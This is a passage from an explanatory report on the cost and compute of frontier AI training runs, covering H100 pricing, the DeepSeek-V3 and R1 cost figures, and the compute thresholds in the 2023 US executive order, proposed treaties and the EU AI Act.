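The amortised cost of an H100 can be put in the same unit. A $30,000 chip that works around the clock for four years costs 86 cents an hour, or $1.73 with its share of the servers and network. The 200-day run in the example used 48 million chip-hours, so its cost could be any of these:

| Basis | Price per chip-hour | Cost of the 200-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Amortised, chips only | $0.86 | $41 million |
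| Amortised, with servers and network | $1.73 | $83 million |
| One-year contract, March 2026 | $2.35 | $113 million |
| Transaction index, October 2026 | $2.74 | $132 million |
| Median advertised price, October 2026 | $3.53 | $169 million |
| Nebius's price from October 2026 | $4.50 | $216 million |

The computation is 6.8 × 10^25 FLOP in every row. A law that applied to runs costing more than $100 million would cover this one if the developer rented the chips, but not if the developer owned them and reported amortised cost.

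The gap between rent and amortised cost depends largely on how long the customer commits. Cape Fear Advisors compared contracts by yearly income per megawatt of data-centre capacity. Contracts of three to six months brought in about $40 million, recent three-year contracts over $20 million, and five-year contracts between $9.7 million and $18.7 million. Building that megawatt cost $8.6 million to $11.4 million a year when spread over five years. By these figures, a developer who rents for a few months pays around four times the amortised cost, partly for the freedom to leave, while the cheapest five-year contract is close to the amortised cost.

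Prices for newer chips vary at least as much. Сизов (2026), in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, gives two prices for an hour on Nvidia's B200 in early December that differ by about a third. Ornn, a firm that publishes prices for computing, put the price at $8.92, up from $6.38 three months before, while SemiAnalysis put it at $6.62, up from $5.52. 中财网 (2026), a Chinese financial site, calculates in *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* that cloud companies can recover the cost of a B200 in about nine months at these rents. If the chip then works for another three years, it will earn several times its price in rent.

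Rents may not stay so high. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, found that GPU rents had risen over the year while the price of using AI models fell. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of servers in late November. The price indexes that Сизов cites had so far shown only a small, one-off dip.

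The high rents also suggest that chips keep their value longer than Cottier and colleagues assumed. At their rate, hardware loses 62% of its value in three years. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* reports that one-year H100 contracts cost $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in early 2023 and $2.10 to $2.70 in April 2026, a fall of about a fifth. In September, the Korean reporter 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, described a 22% rise in H100 rents within a month and attributed it to a shortage of newer chips. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* gives a reason that could last longer, which is that older GPUs can still run freely downloadable models cheaply. Resale value can fall faster than rent, however, because a three-year-old chip has fewer years of work left. Slower depreciation would also change the GPT-4 estimate only modestly. When Cottier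 and colleagues lowered their depreciation rate from 0.14 to 0.10, their estimates fell by 15% on average.

### How costs have grown since GPT-4

Cottier and colleagues found that the amortised cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% range of 2.0 to 2.9. The purchase price of the hardware grew at nearly the same rate, 2.5-fold a year. The team's original summary, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), covered 45 models, and the revised version covered 41. The revision lowered the growth rate for the cloud-price method from 2.6-fold to 2.5-fold but left the amortised estimate at 2.4-fold. That estimate depends on which models are included, and it rises to about 3-fold if the models trained on TPUs are left out.

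The data end in December 2023, when GPT-4 held the record at $40 million, a record it has certainly lost since. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 24 times as much training compute as GPT-4. At the rate of chip progress Cottier and colleagues use, the cost of each operation would fall by a factor of about 2.6 in three years, so Grok 4's final run might have cost nine times as much as GPT-4's, or about $360 million. The same calculation for GPT-6 Astra, with the reported 10^27 FLOP and four years of progress, gives a little over $500 million. Both estimates are crude, since they assume similar utilisation and carry over all the uncertainty in the $40 million. If costs had grown 2.4-fold a year from GPT-4's $40 million, they would have reached about $310 million by July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4. The same growth would give about $900 million by autumn 2026 and $1 billion around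 the start of 2027. The estimate for Grok 4 is slightly above this 2024 trend, and the one for GPT-6 Astra is well below it.

Company-wide spending has grown faster than that trend. Epoch AI estimates that spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year at Anthropic, which spent $433 million in 2023, and threefold a year at OpenAI. But these totals also grow when more people use the models, so they don't measure how quickly the cost of a single run is rising.

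## DeepSeek-V3 and R1: what the $5.6 million figure covered

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company that grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer. In December 2024 it released a language model called V3 and put the cost of training it at $5.576 million. This was the rental cost of V3's final training run. The figure attracted worldwide attention after DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that started from V3, in January 2025. Many readers mistook it for the cost of R1, or for everything DeepSeek had spent up to that point.

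### Chip-hours at two dollars each

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calculates the $5.6 million figure by multiplying the hours that Nvidia H800 chips worked in each stage of training by an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour.

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Further training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
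| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to sell in China under US export rules. It computes as fast as the H100, but the links between chips are slower. DeepSeek's cluster had 2,048 H800s, so pretraining took about 54 days and all three stages took about 57.

The $2 hourly rate is an assumption. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), published by SemiAnalysis, reports that DeepSeek runs most of its own data centres. The company therefore probably never paid anyone $5.576 million for these hours. At $3.53 an hour, the median advertised price of an H100 in October 2026, the same hours would have cost $9.8 million.

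Directly after giving the total, DeepSeek said it excluded the "costs associated with prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes one component of a model to see how much it contributed.) The total covers only chip-hours, so it also excludes salaries. During post-training, V3 learned from the output of a model in the R1 series. The 5,000 hours counted for that stage can hardly include the training of that other model, since DeepSeek later reported 147,000 hours for R1.

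### How much computation the run took

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. The parameter formula gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is about a third of 10^25 and a thirtieth of 10^26, so V3 is below every major legal threshold for advanced models. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the 10^25 threshold.

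Epoch AI checked DeepSeek's reported chip-hours against the computation used to train V3 and found no sign that they were understated, as some commentators had suspected they were. DeepSeek trained V3 largely with 8-bit numbers, and Epoch AI assumed that the H800's top speed for these was 1.5 × 10^15 operations per second. At that speed, the reported hours imply utilisation of only about 23%. At 40% utilisation, the same computation would have needed 1.5 million chip-hours instead of the reported 2.66 million, so the reported number is, if anything, high.

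Moving data between chips plausibly caused the low utilisation. A token's experts are mostly on different chips, so the cluster has to send data between them at layer after layer. Epoch AI estimated that sending every token to its eight experts would move about 10^20 bytes over the run. If all of it went over the slower of the cluster's two networks, this step alone would take 11 days, and the return trips and the backward pass could raise the total above the 55 days that pretraining lasted. To avoid this, DeepSeek moved data while the chips were computing and steered tokens towards experts on nearby chips.

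As a second check, the general scaling formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) give 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours for a model like V3. Neither check can confirm the number of tokens. Anyone can download V3 and verify its size, but the figure of 14.8 trillion tokens comes only from DeepSeek, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*.

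### From $2 million to $1.6 billion

The 2,048 chips would have cost about $50 million to buy. Amodei estimated that 50,000 chips of this generation cost roughly $1 billion, or $20,000 each. At that price DeepSeek's cluster would cost $41 million, and at $30,000 per chip it would cost $61 million. If the chips last four years, the 57-day run used 4% of their working life, which is about $2 million of the purchase price.

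The much larger totals in the press come from Patel and colleagues, who estimated the whole company's hardware. They thought DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, shared with High-Flyer, including about 10,000 H800s and about 10,000 H100s. Most of the rest would have been H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia could still sell in China at the time.

Reports took different numbers from this analysis. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed* used $1.6 billion, the estimate for all of DeepSeek's servers, and TechSpot presented the same sum as the "true costs". David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, wrote of "over $1 billion". Patel and colleagues also gave a minimum they were confident of, more than $500 million for GPUs. They put the cost of operating the clusters at another $944 million, which brings the total with servers to about $2.5 billion.

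The two estimates are closer than they look. Amodei's $1 billion covers only the chips. Applying Cottier and colleagues' multiplier of 1.64 to include the rest of the server gives $1.64 billion, which is close to the other estimate. The match may be luck, because the three types of chip have different prices.

| What the figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|
| Amortised cost of the chips for V3's run, over four years | about $2 million |
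| Rental cost of V3's run, at $2 an hour | $5.576 million |
| Purchase price of the 2,048 chips | about $50 million |
| DeepSeek's spending on GPUs, minimum (Patel and colleagues) | over $500 million |
| All of DeepSeek's servers (Patel and colleagues) | about $1.6 billion |

All five figures can be true at once. V3's run occupied 4% of the estimated 50,000 chips for eight weeks. That many chips can supply 2.788 million chip-hours in less than two and a half days, which leaves the rest of their time for other work. Patel and colleagues mention High-Flyer's trading, research, other training and inference as uses.

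The size of the fleet is the least certain part of the estimate. DeepSeek had not confirmed it, and people repeated it carelessly. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, and Amodei had said the same in interviews before he corrected himself. If the fleet were half as large, the estimate for the servers would fall to about $800 million, but the $5.576 million figure would not change.

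### The dispute of January 2025

When V3 came out, the software developer Simon Willison wrote in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf* that the cost was by far the most interesting detail in the report. He noted that Llama 3.1 405B had taken eleven times as many chip-hours as V3, and concluded that a frontier-class model could now be trained for less than $6 million. His reading was fair because it compared one final run with another.

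On 27 January, after R1 appeared, McKenna (2025) reported in *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek* that DeepSeek claimed to have made R1 in two months for under $6 million, 3 to 5% of what OpenAI had reportedly spent on its reasoning model o1. The two months and the $6 million were figures for V3, not R1. US shares lost over $1 trillion in value that day, according to Meyer (2025), and Nvidia alone lost about $600 billion. The Next Platform's *How Did DeepSeek Train Its AI Model On A Lot Less* explained the reasoning behind such a fall: if a model needs a tenth or a twentieth of the hardware, the AI market could in theory shrink by the same factor. That follows only if developers keep training models of the same quality. Amodei argued that they would put the savings into better models instead, and by late 2026 GPU rental prices were rising.

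Within days, several people called the figure misleading. The investor Gavin Baker quoted DeepSeek's list of exclusions and argued that a $6 million run was possible only for a laboratory that had already spent hundreds of millions on research. Fox Business' *Trump's AI czar flags report questioning DeepSeek's cost of developing AI models* quotes Sacks, who called the number "highly misleading" because it "at best describes the cost of the final training run only". Fortune (2025) reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind made the same point in February.

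DeepSeek had never claimed that the $5.6 million covered everything. The critics' main evidence was a sentence that DeepSeek itself had printed beside the total. Their complaint is fair when aimed at the headlines, but it is a weak criticism of the technical report. DeepSeek did make the figure easier to misread, because the abstract gives 2.788 million chip-hours for the model's "full training" and doesn't mention the exclusions, which come several pages later.

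Critics also made mistakes about what the figure covered. In *Written Testimony* to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Gregory Allen rightly objected that it omitted hundreds of earlier experiments. But he also said, wrongly, that it omitted post-training, for which DeepSeek had counted 5,000 GPU hours.

The gap is much smaller when DeepSeek's training run is compared with another training run. Amodei disclosed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mid-sized Anthropic model from 2024, had cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $20 million to $50 million, it cost four to nine times as much as V3. Comparing DeepSeek's run with an American company's total spending gives a ratio in the hundreds. Amodei thought that even an eightfold saving would have been normal after a year of progress. He had reasons to play down a competitor's achievement, and his essay argued for tighter export controls,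 but the comparison is sound.

### The $294,000 for R1

In September 2025 *Nature* published a revised version of DeepSeek's paper on R1 that added a cost. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the work took 147,000 H800-hours, or $294,000 at the same assumed rate of $2 per hour. R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek produced by applying reinforcement learning directly to V3's base model, took 101,000 of those hours. Creating examples for fine-tuning took 5,000, and training R1 itself took 41,000. DeepSeek trained each model on 512 chips, R1-Zero for about 198 hours and R1 for about 80.

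R1's cost came on top of V3's, bringing the total to about $5.9 million, of which R1 accounted for 5%. DeepSeek also mentioned earlier experiments on A100 chips with a smaller model, but gave no cost for them.

Some coverage then repeated January's misreading with a smaller number. Gizmodo's *We Finally Know How Much It Cost to Train China's Astonishing DeepSeek* gave the cost as $294,000. A Reuters story on CTV News compared that figure with the "much more" than $100 million that OpenAI's Sam Altman had mentioned for training a foundation model, but left out the cost of DeepSeek's own foundation model. The subheading of Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* said DeepSeek made the model for $300,000, though the article explained that about $6 million had first gone into V3. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* also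 made clear that the figure excluded V3's cost.

Patel and colleagues had suspected that DeepSeek kept quiet about R1's compute in January because the amount would reveal a larger stock of chips. The new figures settled that argument. The published cost was less than a third of the about $1 million that Epoch AI had guessed from the details in the paper, and the 512 chips are a quarter of the cluster DeepSeek had already disclosed.

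### A final run and a development programme

A development programme includes the final run, all the experiments, failed runs and abandoned models before it, and any data that other models generate for it. DeepSeek hasn't published a total for all of this, but Epoch AI has estimated one for each of three other companies.

For OpenAI, Epoch AI started from press reports of documents that the company showed investors in 2024. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, which was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion for research and $5 billion in total. It then estimated the cost of the final training runs for models that OpenAI released or announced between about April 2024 and March 2025. The largest was for GPT-4.5, which it assumed used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165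 days at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. The middle of those ranges gives about $390 million, most of the roughly $500 million for all the final runs.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) extended the comparison to MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that had to disclose their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

| Company | Period | Research and development compute | Share for final runs |
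|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The error ranges are wide. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share drops to about 12%. Even so, all three companies spent most of the money on things other than final runs.

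If the $5.9 million for V3 and R1 was between 9.6% and 22.6% of what DeepSeek spent on computing to develop them, the total was $26 million to $61 million. This estimate is rough because the percentages come from three companies that may not resemble DeepSeek, but it is more useful than the $1.6 billion figure for judging what the models cost. It is also well below the hundreds of millions that Baker had in mind.

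The distinction matters for operations as much as for dollars. If V3's final run had accounted for a tenth of the operations in its development, the total would have been 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and V3 would have exceeded 10^25 under a rule that counted experiments. The real total was probably lower, because Denain and Wu measured spending, and experiments tend to perform fewer operations per chip-hour than a final run. They also point out that a company that learns what works from others can skip much of the experimenting. DeepSeek described its methods in detail and released the model, so a competitor training a similar model in 2025 could have expected to pay much closer to $5.6 million than DeepSeek did.

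## The 2023 US executive order: one threshold for runs, another for clusters

Governments can order developers to report information instead of relying on what developers choose to publish. The United States did so in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order set one threshold for large training runs, measured in operations, and another for the hardware that could carry them out, measured by speed. Companies could exceed either threshold as long as they told the government. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025), but some state laws kept the figure for runs.

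### What companies had to report

The order's text, in the Federal Register (2023), concerns "dual-use foundation models". These are broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping a novice to make a biological weapon. Nobody can be sure before training whether a model will have such abilities, so the order set technical thresholds to apply until the Commerce Department wrote its own:

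- more than 10^26 operations to train a model;
- more than 10^23 operations if the training data is mainly biological sequences, such as DNA;
- for a cluster in a single data centre, a theoretical top speed of 10^20 operations per second for training AI, with connections between machines faster than 100 gigabits per second.

Developers had to report training that was under way or planned, how they protected it, who held the finished model's parameters, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous abilities and other flaws. Anyone with a large enough cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power, even if they never trained a model on it.

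The biological threshold, 10^23 operations, was a thousandth of the general one. On H100s at 40% utilisation, a run of that size takes about 70,000 chip-hours, or $140,000 at $2 an hour. The provision includes no explanation for the lower figure, but elsewhere the order commissioned a study of how models trained on biological data could increase biosecurity risks.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing such models. That September it proposed a permanent rule, printed in the Federal Register (2024), under which companies would report every quarter on any runs or clusters above the thresholds that they planned for the next six months. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that the threshold for runs was above "all or virtually all models in use". The rule was still a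 proposal in November, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws. The order was revoked just as models were starting to exceed the 10^26 threshold. Grok-3, which xAI released the following month, took an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the order, like the EU's rules, relied on companies' own figures, with no independent technical way to verify them.

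### From a cluster's speed to the size of a run

Multiplying a cluster's speed by the length of a run gives the number of operations, as in the hardware-based estimate for Llama 3.1 405B. At full speed, a cluster at the hardware threshold would reach the run threshold of 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or 11.6 days. At 40% utilisation, it would need about 29 days. Anyone who owned such a cluster could therefore train a reportable model in about a month. The Commerce Department said it asked about hardware because it wanted to know which companies were developing these models, which planned to, and which had the equipment to do so.

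But a cluster's speed doesn't determine how large its runs are. The 16,384 H100s that trained Llama 3.1 405B have a combined top speed of 1.6 × 10^19 operations per second, about a sixth of the cluster threshold. At 40% utilisation, they would reach the run threshold of 10^26 operations in about six months. At the same utilisation, a cluster at the threshold could repeat the pretraining of DeepSeek-V3 in about 23 hours. Its owner could train a model of that size every day for a year without a reportable run, or use all the chips to answer customers' questions.

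Under the order, companies in general had to report if they met either threshold. A separate provision told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. Those rules would cover a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster that met the speed threshold. A run of 2 × 10^26 operations on a cluster half that fast would trigger the general duty to report, but not the cloud companies' duty.

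The order set a minimum connection speed because chips in a training run constantly exchange results. A hundred thousand chips have the same theoretical speed whether the links between them are slow or fast, but with slow links they are far less useful for training one large model. The proposed rule raised the minimum to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that the machines be in a single data centre.

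### How many H100s reach the threshold

The order defined a floating-point operation as any mathematical operation on floating-point numbers, without specifying how many bits the numbers have. This matters a lot for a cluster, because the same chip is faster with shorter numbers. Some chips can also skip certain zeros in a calculation, a feature called sparsity, and chipmakers often advertise the higher speed this allows.

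| How the H100's speed is counted | Operations per second | H100s needed for 10^20 | Price at $30,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers | 989 trillion | 101,000 | $3.0 billion |
| 8-bit numbers | 1,979 trillion | 50,500 | $1.5 billion |
| 8-bit numbers with sparsity | 3,958 trillion | 25,300 | $0.8 billion |

A cluster of 100,000 H100s would fall just below the threshold on the first line and reach almost twice the threshold on the second. The second line seems the better reading, because "theoretical maximum" suggests the fastest format usable for training, and DeepSeek has shown that 8-bit training works on a large scale. The 11.6 days would then be an underestimate for many runs. A cluster of 50,500 H100s training with 16-bit numbers would take 23 days to reach 10^26 operations at full speed and 58 days at 40% utilisation.

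The proposed rule removed some of this uncertainty. It specified speed "without sparsity", which rules out the last line, and it counted a multiplication and the addition after it as two operations. (Counting them as one would have doubled the number of chips in every line.) It left open whether to measure speed with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers.

### Why a speed threshold isn't a price threshold

A speed threshold, like a limit on hardware spending, applies to the hardware a developer has, however the developer uses it. But the same speed costs less with each generation of chips, so developers can reach the threshold with less spending. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay from July 2026, chip prices for a given amount of computation fall 30% a year. At that rate, matching the speed of a $3 billion cluster would cost about $1 billion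 after three years and $500 million after five.

A fixed speed threshold therefore applies to more and more owners, as the Commerce Department expected when it promised to update the figures. A fixed dollar threshold instead exempts faster and faster clusters. Using speed also avoids having to decide what Google's own chips are worth, or whether a developer that rents its hardware has bought anything.

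A limit on the number of chips is simpler still, but much like a dollar threshold, it allows more computing power as chips get faster. A commentary from Fudan University describes a US export rule under which a project buying more than 1,000 chips would probably need prior government approval. A thousand A100s have a combined speed of 3.1 × 10^17 operations per second, and a thousand H100s have more than three times that.

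### Limits in proposed international agreements

Some proposed international agreements use the same two measures to prohibit or license AI development, not just to learn about it. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* and found numerical thresholds in four, all from 2025. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. The other three are Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025), a plan for a global "pause button" by Al Ramiah and colleagues, and *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues.

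| | Runs prohibited above | Runs reported, monitored or licensed above | Hardware or speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | no limit | 10^26 FLOP | reported from 10^20 FLOP/s |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | monitored above 16 H100s (1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none given | none given |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | licensed above 10^17 FLOP/s, prohibited above 10^19 |
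| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | licensed above 10^18 FLOP/s, prohibited above 10^20 |

The highest and lowest thresholds for prohibiting runs differ by a factor of a thousand. A limit of 10^27 operations would have allowed every run known in 2025, while a limit of 10^24 would have ruled out even DeepSeek-V3.

The match in the table between Aguirre's 10^20 and the executive order's is misleading. Keep the Future Human's *Example implementation of a gate closure* uses the number to limit inference, or how fast a developer may run a finished AI system, whereas the order's figure was the theoretical speed of a cluster.

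Dividing a run threshold by a speed threshold gives the time a cluster at the speed threshold would need, running at full speed, to reach the run threshold. For the executive order, that time is 11.6 days, so the speed threshold covered owners who could soon train a reportable model. For the prohibitions in *A Narrow Path*, it is 10^8 seconds, or more than three years. The largest cluster allowed would be too slow to reach the prohibited size in any practical time, so the hardware limit is the stricter of the two.

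Scher and colleagues chose their hardware figure with this in mind. Sixteen H100s, using 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation, take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, the threshold for monitoring runs, and two years to reach 10^24, the threshold for prohibiting them. Small groups of chips could therefore stay outside inspected facilities. The draft would subject larger groups to inspection whatever their use, including a single rack of 72 recent Nvidia GPUs.

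The draft also deals with the ambiguity over number formats by multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number, so an H100 gets the same score from 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits as from 1,978 trillion at 8 bits. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which Scher and colleagues mention because few individuals own that much AI hardware, but the price isn't part of the definition. If chips get 30% cheaper each year, the same capacity will cost about $170,000 after three years, and many more small firms will own it. The draft lets a technical body change the threshold.

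### Why MIRI's limit is so low

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* concedes that a limit on abilities would be better than one on operations. But developers learn a model's abilities only after training it, when it may be too late. Scaling laws don't solve this problem, because they forecast how well a model will predict text, which is hard to translate into abilities, and they assume that algorithms and data stay the same.

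Nobody knows how many operations training a superintelligence would take, so MIRI argues for stopping well short of that point. A second reason is that algorithms improve, which reduces the computation needed for a given level of ability about threefold a year. MIRI expected an agreement to take one to two years to come into force, and by then a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what took 3 to 9 × 10^24 when MIRI chose the figure. For the same reason, the draft would also restrict research into better algorithms.

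An obvious objection to the proposed limit is that much larger runs have already taken place without catastrophe. Grok 4 took about 500 times as much compute as the limit allows, and MIRI agreed that the frontier models of the time weren't yet dangerous in the relevant sense. If training became three times as efficient each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take more than five years to match one 500 times larger. Expected progress before the treaty takes effect therefore justifies only a small part of the margin, although MIRI thought that recent progress had been much faster than threefold. Whether the rest is justified depends on how much caution the uncertainty calls for. That caution would be very restrictive, since a run at the limit costs only about $1 million, and the draft would forbid anything larger unless the technical body made an exception, for example for medical technology or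 self-driving vehicles.

Scher and colleagues compare their limit to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which restricted the size of warships and required the signatories to scrap dozens they already had. Their draft, by contrast, would let people keep using existing models but would limit further training of any one model to 10^23 FLOP.

Agreement on any such number looks distant. In September 2026 President Trump rejected an industry proposal to slow frontier development, saying America must stay ahead of China. Hsiao (2026), in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, reports that even the executive behind the proposal conceded that the two countries might not be able to achieve a verifiable limit.

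A more recent proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), would cap the share of an AI company's computing that goes to making models more capable, rather than set a threshold for runs or clusters. Auditors would check how companies divide their computing. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. The longer version on the proposal's website (Dean and Larsen, 2026) measures the shares in GPU-hours. Under the same cap, a company with ten times as many chips could still use ten times as much computing to make its models more capable.

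## The EU AI Act: which operations count toward 10^25

The European Union's AI Act (2024) sets a threshold for large training runs that is still in force and is a tenth of the one in the 2023 executive order. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and therefore to pose a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The article refers to the "cumulative" amount of computation but doesn't list what to add up. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains this in the most detail. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation, but the Commission enforces these rules and bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

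### Duties above the threshold

All developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Those whose models pose a systemic risk must also evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence can skip some of the documentation unless the model poses a systemic risk.

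A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that a model will cross it. The Commission expects developers to estimate the total before pretraining starts. In the notification, the developer gives the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explains the method. A developer whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep counting, because later work on the same model adds to the total.

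The developer can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission. It has to show that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, for example with benchmark scores or forecasts of them. Safeguards don't help its case, because the Commission treats them as managing a risk that still exists. The extra duties apply while the Commission considers the argument and end only if the Commission accepts it.

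The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises over time. A model trained on 2 × 10^25 FLOP would have been among the largest in 2023. Its developer would have a much better argument that it lacks high-impact capabilities in late 2026, when the largest run is probably near 10^27 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it is capable or influential enough.

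### What the Commission counts

As a general rule, developers count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes all computation that directly changes the parameters, whether in pretraining or fine-tuning.

Synthetic data is training data generated by another model or an earlier version of the same one. If it isn't publicly accessible, the developer counts the forward passes that generated it, including those for discarded examples. If a model generates 100 examples and the developer trains on the best ten, the forward passes for all 100 count, because the developer needed all of them to find the ten.

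When a developer merges the parameters of several models, or starts a new model from an old one's parameters, the computation that trained those earlier parameters also counts.

The Commission lets developers leave out:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible, since it may look the same as any other public data;
- tests that only measure the model, such as evaluations and red-teaming;
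- research that helps only through what the staff learn from it, including failed experiments with synthetic data;
- training a "parent" model whose outputs a new model learns from, a technique called distillation;
- training auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores answers during reinforcement learning;
- recomputing intermediate results to save memory.

Because research is excluded, DeepSeek-V3's total stays at about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP however many experiments came before it. The exclusion for parent models could matter even more. A developer can train a large model with 10^26 FLOP and use it to teach a small one, and none of the 10^26 counts toward the small model's total. The large model adds only the forward passes it runs to generate private training examples.

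### Methods and the 30% margin

Developers may use any method they believe is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report, as long as they document their assumptions. The guidelines describe the same two approaches that worked for Llama 3.1 405B, one based on hardware and the other on the model's architecture. Every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision.

In one of the Commission's worked examples, an unnamed image generator took 200,000 chip-hours on A100s to train, or 7.2 × 10^8 chip-seconds. The Commission assumes a peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second per chip and 50% utilisation, which gives 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP, and it rounds this to 10^23.

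With this margin, a developer that reports 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP may have used anything from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25. Any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 therefore doesn't establish whether the model exceeds the 10^25 threshold. Epoch AI's estimate for Mistral Large, 1.1 × 10^25, is in that range.

The guidelines also appear to contain an error. They allow the formula of six operations per parameter per token for "large" language models, defined as those with many more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens in their input. Every modern language model easily meets this definition, since a twelfth of a million-token input is only about 83,000. The scaling-law research behind the rule compares the input length with the width of the model's layers, which is much smaller than the parameter count. A developer who followed the guidelines literally could leave out the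 operations used for attention when training on very long texts, where they add a lot to the total.

### The Joint Research Centre's study

Before publishing the guidelines, the Commission received advice from a pool of outside experts that its Joint Research Centre set up. Erben and colleagues, who wrote the pool's study on training compute, propose counting a computation if it either directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Their study doesn't represent the Commission's position.

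The study's example for the second question is AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Before each move it searched through possible continuations, which took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations. Learning from the resulting position took only about 10^11, so counting just the learning would include about 0.2% of the operations. The study counts the search too, because the positions came from the program's level of play at that moment and would have been much less useful for training a different program. The Act wouldn't cover AlphaGo Zero because it could only play Go, but language models also produce their own practice attempts during reinforcement learning.

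Auxiliary models are harder to classify. The study's example is Tülu 405B, a version of Llama 3.1 405B that the Allen Institute for AI trained further. In one stage, several models wrote answers to the same questions, another model graded them, and Tülu learned to prefer the better answers. The study leaves out the work of producing the answers and grades because they could help to train any model. It counts the learning itself, at six operations per parameter per token. It also counts two more for a reference copy of the model, which calculated how likely it would have been to give each answer, because those likelihoods are of no use for training anything else.

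With 150 million tokens, the total is about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, or roughly 1/80,000 of the compute used to pretrain Llama. Tülu's average test score still rose from 58.2 to 61.2. The study acknowledges that low-compute techniques like this can improve the abilities that worry regulators.

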